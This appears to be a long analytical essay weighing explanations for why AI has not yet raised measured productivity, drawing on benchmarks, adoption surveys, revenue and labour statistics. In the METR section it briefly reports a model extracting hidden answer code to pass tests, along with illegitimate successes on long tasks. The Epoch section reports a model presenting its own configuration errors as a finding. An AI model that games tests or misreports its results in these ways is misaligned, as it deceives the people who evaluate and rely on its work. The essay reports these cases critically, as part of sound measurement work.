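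Fable 5's 15.8% is less than a third of what a second professional would score. If two equally good designers did the same project and the judges never called a tie, each would win half the time. Ties would raise both scores, so human performance is somewhere above 50% but below 100%, depending on how often judges call them.

The failures are also easy to see. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with the centre stone swapped for one of a different cut. Fable 5's version was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a handsome picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was misshapen and had no textures. The Center shows three of Fable 5's deliverables and says a client would not accept any of them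 as finished.

These results are strong evidence against the view that AI can already do most paid work and firms are just slow to adopt it. They are not decisive, because the index leans towards visual and audio work that requires operating graphics programs, which agents are still bad at. A sample with more writing, bookkeeping and programming might give a higher rate. But the projects are also self-contained, so they leave out much of what Patel thinks AI finds hardest, such as learning a client's preferences over months.

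Productivity figures for 2023 to 2025 cover years in which the best agent could do at most a few per cent of these projects. That is enough to explain why AI wasn't replacing freelancers then, without a lag or an accounting error.

An automation rate of 15.8% might not save anyone money either. The Center capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. Suppose a firm gave it every project, spent the full $150 each time, and paid a professional $600 whenever the result wasn't good enough. Even if checking were free, the AI would have to succeed on 150/600 = 25% of projects for the firm to break even. In practice the threshold is lower, since many projects cost less than the cap, and a firm could reserve AI for the kinds of project it does well. Even so, the sixfold rise in the automation rate could have left many clients with no reason to hand over whole projects.

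#### Longer projects were not harder

The Center also compared AI's success rates with how long each project had taken the professional. If AI fails because small errors pile up, it should do much worse on long projects than on short ones. Suppose each hour of work carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins the project, and AI succeeds on 15.8% of 25-hour projects. It should then succeed on 69% of 5-hour projects and only 2.5% of 50-hour projects. The Center instead found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

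The outcome of this kind of work seems to depend on whether a project includes something AI can't do. Simple compounding of errors, as in the previous section's 100-step example, doesn't describe it. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. That pattern fits a lack of capability better than a lack of reliability.

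I can't rule out compounding altogether, though, partly because even the best model succeeded on only 38 projects, which is too few to estimate a slope precisely.

The critic agent catches some mistakes during the task, so errors compound less. The hours a person needs are also only a rough guide to the number of steps an AI takes. Within a single field such as programming, though, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI.

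#### An AI judge was too generous

Human judging is expensive, so the Center built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge to agree with human evaluators on four older models, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%. The judge ranked two newer models in the right order but gave them automation rates more than twice as high as human evaluators did. Its rate was 17.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with the evaluators' 6.3%, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, compared with their 8.3%.

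The Center's explanation is that judging such work takes the same skills as doing it. To notice GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and an AI that can't reliably use the software won't do that. This matters for the reliability threshold because the cheapest way to check AI work would be to have another AI do it, and a firm that tried this for such work would accept a lot of bad output. It is also a reason to distrust high scores on realistic tasks that only an AI has graded.

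### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

On the Remote Labor Index, a project that is nearly good enough counts the same as a very poor one, whereas Epoch AI's tests give partial credit. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

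The two leading models met 65% of the marking criteria, but Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected all of this work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models also fell short. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities.

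Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the test will only contain tasks that AI can't yet do, and the average score could stay near two thirds even as AI takes over more tasks. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of automation than the score.

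#### Missing capability or missing reliability?

A score of 65% could mean that AI lacks some ability the job needs, or that it has the ability but sometimes makes mistakes. One attempt per task can't show whether a model would fail the same criteria again. It would help to repeat each task and to measure how long a person takes to find the faults and how long to repair them.

Suppose a researcher needs ten hours to write a short report, an AI draft takes almost no time, and a colleague needs one hour to find the draft's faults. If fixing them takes two hours, AI saves seven of the ten hours. A firm that produces many such reports should then see a gain, and if it doesn't, the likely reasons are how it uses the saved time or how the gain is measured. If fixing the faults takes nine hours, AI saves nothing, and calling the draft "65% complete" is misleading. If finding the faults takes eight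 hours and fixing them takes one, AI saves only one hour. The obstacle in that case is reliability, because the draft is mostly sound but nobody can tell which parts to trust without a long check.

Hong and colleagues describe one failure that looks more like a reliability problem and another that looks more like a missing ability. In the first, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader might have to go through the raw results to notice the mistake, but fixing it could be as simple as raising the limit and rerunning the experiment. In the second, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but crammed far too much into one chart. Anyone can see that at a glance, but a designer may have to start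 over.

AI's shortcomings on real work may increasingly come from missing abilities rather than simple errors. The management professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) adds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that simple errors and hallucinations are no longer the reason. If he is right, more checks won't close the gap.

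Epoch or any other employer could settle the matter by having half its staff finish AI drafts and the other half do the same tasks from scratch, then comparing the hours each group takes. The experiment would cost little more than the marking does, and it would produce an estimate of the money saved instead of a rubric score.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of task an AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first times skilled contractors on most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to predict the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which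 that chance is 50% and 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per hour, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. The actual curve of success rate against task length is flatter because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

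Those thirds help with the question about Epoch's scores. If GPT-5 succeeded on half its attempts at the mixed tasks, the tasks it always failed made up two thirds of all its failures. Its 50% success rate would then mostly reflect tasks it apparently couldn't do at all, rather than unreliability. This was an older model on software tasks, and somebody would have to repeat the calculation for current models and other work.

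METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result, since a perfect model would score only 99% if one task in a hundred had a wrong answer key.

The fitted curve gives a rough idea of what the figure might be. With t for the length of the task and H for the 50% horizon, GPT-5's two horizons imply that

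chance of success ≈ 1 / (1 + (t/H)^0.8).

On this curve, the 99% horizon is about 1/280 of the 50% horizon, or half a minute for GPT-5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, which would put its 99% horizon at two or three minutes. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But they suggest how a model could complete half of all day-long programming tasks and still not be safe to leave unsupervised on a short one.

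#### How far to trust the horizons

METR warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Metavert notes that, as of October 2026, METR had published no horizons for several newer models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

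Cheating is part of the difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had exploited faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert also cites a finding that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. An employer would have the same trouble with an agent that passes the automatic checks without doing the work, because a person would then have to review more than those checks cover.

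The human completion times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than the length of the horizons, which is what an employer deciding whether to use AI needs to know.

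A larger gap separates METR's tasks from ordinary jobs. The tasks are well specified, and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also compares AI with a capable newcomer, who is slower than an employee who knows the project. An AI can therefore have a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks and still fail most freelance projects, which supports the claim that scores on tidy tasks overstate what AI can do in a job.

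### Trials of developer speed

The tests so far measure whether AI can finish a job alone, but firms can also gain if AI makes their employees faster. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools from early that year slowed experienced software developers by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. The developers believed that AI had sped them up, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys of how much time people think AI saves them.

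That result is out of date because the tools have changed so much, but it still helps explain the statistics of the time. People expected AI to help most with programming. If skilled programmers were getting no faster on code they knew well, there was no gain for slow firms to waste or for statisticians to miss. The trial didn't cover beginners or people working on unfamiliar code, who may have done better.

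The newest trial, a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two AI models. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, working 1.8 times as fast.

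A gain of that size between two models released in the same year is striking, but nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the pilot didn't measure how much faster AI makes people overall. Combining this gain with the 2025 slowdown would be a mistake, because the people and the tasks were different. The task was also close to ideal for AI, because anyone can check whether a program runs faster by timing it, with almost no effort.

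If larger trials confirm the speed-up, overstated capability and unreliability will become poor explanations for a lack of gains in easily checked programming. If a software firm's staff finish such tasks nearly twice as fast but its measured output does not rise, the cause must lie elsewhere in the firm, such as a bottleneck or slow reorganisation, or in how the statistics value its software.

### Gradual improvement and sudden adoption

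The reliability explanation implies that firms will start using AI for a task soon after AI's success rate on it passes the threshold. How sudden adoption would look depends partly on whether AI goes from useless to excellent at one group of tasks within months or gets a little better at nearly everything at once.

In 2026, researchers at MIT tested AI on examples of work based on more than 10,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. All the tasks involved at least some text. People with experience of the job judged whether the AI's output was at least minimally good enough to use without human intervention. The preliminary results showed mostly gradual improvement across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps.

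METR's figures also imply a fairly slow climb for tasks of any given length. Metavert puts the time in which horizons double at about 129 days. If that pace continued and the curve kept GPT-5's shape, the success rate on a typical task would take about

- ten months to rise from 50% to 80%,
- another year to reach 95%,
- and another year after that to reach 99%.

A firm that can use AI with an 80% success rate, because it can easily check the output, would therefore start using it about two years before a firm that needs 99%. Faster progress would shorten the gap proportionally.

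AI can still improve quickly at particular tasks. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models could barely beat the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* at first, but half a year later they won more than 90% of their games at the basic difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that software tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model that becomes able to do the 2-minute tasks should soon manage the 30-minute ones too. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

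Even if AI improves gradually, a firm can adopt it suddenly for a single task, because a small improvement near the threshold can let the firm stop checking AI's output. But firms have different checking costs and different losses from errors, so they would reach their thresholds at different times. Thousands of sudden switches could add up to a smooth rise in adoption over several years, which is also what diffusion lag would produce. National adoption figures therefore can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would take records of how often AI succeeds at a particular task, what checking costs, and when each firm began to use AI for that task.

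## Reading data on use and spending

Nobody keeps such detailed records for the whole economy, so the available evidence comes from surveys of firms and workers, payment data and the revenue of AI companies. These sources measure four different things: the share of firms that use AI, the share of workers who use it, how much each user relies on it, and how much money is spent on it. News reports tend to call any of these the adoption rate.

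Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it for two hours of a 40-hour week. So 10% of firms use AI, but 70% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and 35% use it themselves. Workers use AI for 1.75% of all working hours. If each user's subscription costs $40 a month and the average monthly wage is $5,000, spending on AI is 0.28% of wages. A headline could correctly report any of these five percentages.

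If AI's capability is overstated, many firms should try it, find that it can't do the work, and stop paying. In a milder version, where AI helps with small parts of many jobs but still can't do most paid work, use could keep spreading for years, as long as it stayed limited to those small parts. If reliability is the obstacle, people should use AI heavily where they can check its output quickly and very little where mistakes do serious harm, and use for each task should jump once AI becomes reliable enough to do it.

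If diffusion lag is the explanation, AI use should follow an S-curve, growing slowly, speeding up, and levelling off as the last firms join, with young and well-organised firms adopting first. If measurement failure is the explanation, there should be deep use and large time savings that don't appear in measured output. Measurement failure is the easiest of the four explanations to test with this kind of data, because a gain that statisticians miss should still be visible in how people spend their working day.

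### The share of firms

The main source for the share of firms using AI is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, counting only AI used "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to 17.3%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that it had reached 24.6% at the start of October 2026.

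The question changed again on 19 October. Under an executive order, the Bureau now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name has not obviously changed the answers. *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that 13.9% of firms now say they don't know, up from 10 or 11% a year ago, but nobody has shown that the new name is the cause.

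There is little sign of firms giving up on AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which use at large companies appeared to be falling, as if AI's capabilities had been overstated and firms were disappointed. Willison updated the chart a year later. Under the broader survey question, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

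The share of all firms using AI has been rising faster, as expected in the early part of an S-curve. It rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to 19 April and by 4 points in the next 22 weeks. On the standard (logistic) S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year, and over the past year that factor was about 1.65. If that factor holds, half of firms would be using AI around the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033. This projection assumes that nearly every firm will eventually adopt AI, but it gives the diffusion-lag explanation a timetable that later data can test.

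Firms have also become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed summarises a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans with their actual use six months later. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. If AI regularly disappointed the firms that tried it, their plans should have continued to exceed their actual use.

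The firms that lead in AI use are roughly the ones that diffusion lag predicts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the four-country survey of executives that Rogelberg described, found more use at younger and more productive firms. Firm size is harder to interpret. If legal reviews and procurement were the main cause of delay, the smallest businesses should be well ahead, but only 23% of firms with one to four employees use AI. A yes-or-no question favors large firms, since one user among hundreds of staff can be enough for a yes. Yet use is slightly lower, at 21%, among firms with five to nine employees, even though they have more potential users than the smallest firms. That is at best weak evidence that bureaucracy holds AI back.

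A firm that reports using AI may be doing very little with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey in the winter of 2025–26. About 117,000 businesses answered them. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. In 65% of the firms whose workers used generative AI, the workers used it for three kinds of task or fewer. Writing and editing were by far the most common, at 85%.

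Bonney and colleagues also found that 66% of users relied on AI only to help people with tasks, and that most firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a few. The use of AI for marketing copy and editing fits the reliability explanation, because the person who asked for the text can judge it by reading. That explanation also predicts little use in production and sourcing, where an error can stop a factory. But the same pattern would appear if AI were better at writing than at running a supply chain.

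### Why the surveys disagree

In late 2025, the measured share using AI was 18%, 41% or 78%, depending on the survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes much of the difference to what each survey counts. The Census Bureau's 18% is a share of firms, and 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. The 41% is a share of workers. The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which weights firms by employment, so it is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI for something.

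When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census Bureau's answers by employment, the share rose from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. The rest of the gap must come mostly from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen notes that the Bureau designed its original question to pick up significant use, and firms may still read it that way. Senior executives may feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

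The wording of a survey question can affect reported AI use more than a year of real growth does. In manufacturing, the reported share using AI rose by 159% when the question asked about use in any business function instead of only in "producing goods or services", although the factories had hardly changed.

Payment data avoid the problem of wording but have other problems. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid an AI company during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that adoption by this measure reached 55.9% in September 2026, but notes that the sample contains only Ramp's customers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that these figures miss free tools, AI features in other software, and how heavily customers use what they pay for.

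Surveys of workers' AI use report different headline figures, but their results are close when they count the same frequency of use. Gallup found that 50% of employees used AI at work in February 2026, up from 21% in mid-2023, and that 13% used it daily, as reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) puts the share at 55% in March. The St. Louis Fed reports 39.2% for the second quarter, but it counts only people who used generative AI in the past week. Three in ten of the Census Bureau's AI users had not used it in the past week, which leaves 38.5% of all workers, close to the St. Louis Fed's figure. Another 24% of the Census Bureau's AI users had used it every day, which is 13% of all workers and matches Gallup's figure for daily use.

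Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) gives newer figures for the third quarter, when 53% of American workers used AI at least a few times a year but only 16% used it daily.

### Hours saved

Hours of use are a better guide to the effect on output than the number of users. According to St. Louis Fed figures, weekly use at work rose from 28.2% to 39.2% of employed adults between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the time they said it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all working hours.

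Dividing the total time saved by the number of weekly users gives a saving per user of 5.7% of working time in 2024 and 5.6% in 2026, or a little over two hours a week. This assumes that those users work average hours. The Census Bureau's household survey gives a similar figure. Among people who had used AI in the past week, 31% said it saved one to two hours and 15% said more than four. The average is about two hours if "more than four" is counted as six. So the total time saved grew because more people used AI, while the saving per user stayed about the same even though the models improved greatly over those two years.

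One possible reason is that newer users have less suitable work or less practice, and pull the average down while experienced users save more than they did. People may also be poor judges of time saved, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial were. Two surveys can agree and both be wrong, because both ask people to guess. A third, growing problem is that if a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all night, a survey of assisted hours may count only the ten minutes.

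If these answers are accurate, though, a large hidden gain is unlikely. The time saved grew by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters. If every saved hour had gone into extra output, annual productivity growth would have been about a third of a percentage point higher. Statisticians could easily miss an increase that small, but it would not be a boom. The hidden gain could be larger if AI mainly improves the quality of work, or if firms are investing heavily in reorganisation, since neither would appear in these answers.

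#### Who uses AI for the same task

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at which work people use AI for. It draws on four rounds of a national survey between August 2025 and May 2026, which showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation, then asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. It found that use was "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share was above 70% in only one in six occupations and for none of the tasks.

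A limit on what AI can do should affect everyone who does the same task. If AI can analyse a spreadsheet well enough for one accountant, it should do so for the next. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, and that people whose jobs include one task that suits AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that workers put in a one-off effort to learn the tool and then find further uses for it. That supports diffusion lag and implies that workers will use AI for more tasks even if the models don't improve.

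The inference has a weakness, since two people can do very different work under the same task description. For example, one accountant's spreadsheet might be tidy while another's is full of exceptions that only she understands. Patel thinks this sort of difference matters most.

Some of the differences in use between jobs look more like effects of the reliability threshold. Use is lowest in personal services and physical work, and Bick and colleagues suggest that liability may limit it where care or safety is involved. Clerical workers use AI less than their tasks would predict, possibly because of privacy and compliance rules, while people with a lot of autonomy use it more. Some people also don't want to use AI. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) describes Gallup data in which nearly half of non-users had ethical objections or worries about privacy and security, and a more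 accurate model would not resolve the ethical objections.

AI companies' logs are a poor substitute for such surveys. They leave out people who don't use AI, and the software that sorts conversations into tasks usually has no information about the user's job. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written materials, an official task of occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Lawyers and researchers also edit, but as part of a larger task that the log doesn't show.

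Helping with a task is also different from taking it over. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,106 employed adults surveyed said AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a colleague or contractor. Delegation is closer to what the Remote Labor Index tests, and this result would be surprising if AI could do no paid work by itself. But one task may be a very small part of a person's job.

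### The revenue test

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer. In his December 2025 essay, Patel argued that firms would willingly spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could do what knowledge workers do, since those workers earn tens of trillions. He put the AI companies' revenue lower by a factor of roughly 10,000.

That was too low even then. Anthropic alone took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $5.6 billion annualized. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the gap was a factor of about 5,400 before counting any other company. A year later, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI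 at $100 billion by July. Against $30 trillion, the gap is now a factor of 300.

Patel expected AI models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. The revenue is on course to arrive years early. It is still only a third of 1% of the wages, however, and what that implies depends on price:

revenue ÷ wages = share of the work AI does × AI's price relative to a person's.

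In the earlier example of the contract summary, AI cost $2 and a lawyer $120. If that price ratio held everywhere, AI revenue of 0.33% of wages would mean that AI was already doing 20% of knowledge work. If AI cost a quarter as much as a person, as it would on an average Remote Labor Index project at the full $150 budget, it would be doing 1.3%. Patel's test assumes that firms pay as much for AI as they would be willing to, but competition between AI companies can keep prices far below wages even when the work is just as good. The surveys of hours suggest that the true share is closer to 1.3% than to 20%. Low revenue is therefore evidence that AI does little of the work, but much weaker evidence than the 300-fold gap between wages and AI revenue suggests.

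The sum also has errors in both directions. It includes some revenue from consumers and from people doing things nobody would have hired a worker for, and it leaves out Google, Microsoft and anyone who runs a free model on their own computers.

Revenue does clearly show that customers have not lost interest. The share of American firms using AI rose by about two fifths between November 2025 and October 2026, while Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Most of that growth must therefore have come from customers spending more or switching from other suppliers. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find a similar split. Companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The reliability threshold predicts very heavy use by a few customers, provided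 that those customers mostly do work that is easy to check, such as programming. A breakdown of revenue by kind of work would show whether they do.

#### The slowdown in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing by 144% in the second. Those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so the increase in dollars shrank too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Fortune also reported problems at OpenAI in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

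Revenue growing at 47% a quarter more than quadruples in a year, so this is not yet the stall we would expect if AI's capabilities were overstated. An AI company's growth might also slow for other reasons.

- It may be losing customers to a competitor. In Ramp's data, OpenAI's share of paying businesses levelled off after late 2025, while Anthropic's climbed until it had the most paying businesses of any provider that Ramp tracks.
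- It may be short of computing power. Anthropic blamed its operating loss for the quarter mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which a company with capacity to spare would have no reason to sign.
- Prices may be falling. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. If companies passed all of that on to customers, a year of flat revenue would mean three times as much use.

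Stalled spending would support the explanation that AI's capability is overstated if it stalled across the whole industry at once, while prices held steady and data centres had spare capacity. That pattern would suggest that customers had found what AI is good for and stopped expanding their use.

### Three ways to misread the figures

Some companies buy AI because they are afraid of being left behind. A first contract may reflect only the buyer's hopes or a wish to please its board, and Benaich notes that a company can pay for a subscription its staff rarely use. Renewals are more informative, especially where the price depends on use, because by then the customer knows what it got. WRKdefined's *The Deployment Paradox* describes data showing that use of ChatGPT's business version grew substantially after adoption across more than 1,500 organisations. One would not expect that growth if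 fear were the main motive for buying, though the data may omit customers who cancelled.

AI inside other software causes both undercounts and overcounts. An accountant whose bookkeeping program now sorts receipts with AI may tell the Census Bureau that her firm doesn't use any, and Ramp doesn't count her payment either because it goes to the software company. A software company can also add an AI feature that few people want, raise the price for everyone and describe the increase as AI revenue. Unlike a price list alone, records of how often people use the feature would help identify these errors.

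Staff may also hide their use of AI from their employer. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so some workers were using AI that their firm had not formally adopted. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because so many executives now report using AI. Hidden use could matter more for productivity. An employee who finishes an hour early and tells nobody produces the same output in the same recorded hours. To an economist this would look just like measurement failure, but better statistics would not find any missing output, because the employee produced nothing extra. An employer could detect the spare hour by raising targets and seeing whether staff meet them without working longer.

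## Reading the productivity statistics

The official productivity figures could easily fail to show a gain as small as the one implied by the hours workers say AI saves them, but they should show a much larger one. The figures have looked good lately, though it is hard to tell whether AI has contributed.

### What each explanation predicts

If AI can't do most paid work, productivity growth should drift back towards its old rate once the effect of whatever raised it fades. Productivity should grow no faster in industries that use AI heavily than in other industries, unless they sell it. Total factor productivity might even fall, because a data centre that nobody gets much use from adds to inputs but not to output.

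That drag could be big enough to notice. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites census data showing that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion. An imported server adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, because it is added as investment and subtracted as an import, but it adds to the country's capital. If servers cost their owners 35% a year in lost value and a normal return, an extra $400 billion of them raises inputs by $140 billion a year, or about 0.5% of American output. TFP falls by roughly that much unless the servers produce at least $140 billion of output a year.

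If reliability is the obstacle, productivity growth should pick up first in industries where people can check the work easily, such as software, and it should appear in TFP as well as labour productivity. If diffusion lag is the obstacle, firms buy equipment before they know how to use it well, so capital per hour should rise before TFP does, and TFP should rise first in the industries that reorganised earliest.

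If measurement failure is the explanation, the firms that invest most in reorganisation will have the worst-looking figures during the dip in the J-curve, so heavy users of AI could show slower measured growth than other firms. Poor deflators would also hide gains, but measured growth would not overshoot later.

### The third quarter of 2026

On 8 December the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that labour productivity in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, with output up 4.9% and hours unchanged. An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity rose about 1.2% in the quarter itself.

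Productivity was up 2.4% from a year earlier, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.2%. That productivity growth is almost exactly the average rate since 2019, so the year looks ordinary even though the quarter on its own looks like a boom.

The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay, fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall may have little to do with AI replacing workers. The share had already set a record low of 52.8% one quarter earlier, and Gregory Daco, chief economist of EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, cost discipline and capital spending.

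The labour share is more useful as a check on the J-curve. Suppose the insurance broker from the earlier example pays $6 million a year in wages, or 60% of its $10 million of output. While ten of its staff are reorganising the firm, wages stay the same but measured output drops to $9 million, so the labour share rises to 67%. If firms across the country were putting a fast-growing amount of paid time into uncounted investment, that should push up the measured labour share. A record low is therefore mild evidence against a large hidden boom in reorganisation, though wider profit margins could outweigh the upward pressure.

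Manufacturing productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5%, revised from a first estimate of a 0.3% rise, and was 0.1% lower than a year before. We can learn little about AI from this decline because the slump is much older than the technology. Factory productivity grew by 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown by only 0.3% a year since. The Bureau also measures output differently for factories than for all business, and warns against comparing the two figures directly.

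The most impressive figure in the release is the 5.0% rise in nonfinancial corporations' productivity over the year, but it is hard to believe. In its January release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put these companies at about 51% of GDP and all nonfarm business at about 76%, so they make up roughly two thirds of nonfarm business. If their productivity rose by 5.0% and that of nonfarm business as a whole by only 2.4%, then productivity in the remaining third, which consists of banks, insurers, partnerships and the self-employed, must have fallen by about 3%.

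Maybe it did, but a mismatch in the data seems more likely. The Bureau calculates nonfinancial corporate output by adding up costs and incomes, whereas the wider figure starts from GDP, which statisticians build mainly from spending. The two methods should give the same result but often don't. The corporate figure also has a record of large revisions. In January the Bureau cut its estimate of nonfinancial corporations' productivity growth in 2024 from 4.3% to 2.6%.

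### How much one quarter can change

The first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026, published on 5 November, was 3.6%. A month later it was revised to 4.9%, almost entirely because newer data raised estimated output growth by 1.2 percentage points. The revision was bigger than the effect most economists expect AI to have on annual growth.

Revisions can also lower an estimate. The Bureau first put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8% (Used Car News, *Productivity Jumped in Q4*). Within three weeks it had cut that figure to 1.8% (FloorDaily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026), and later to 1.6%.

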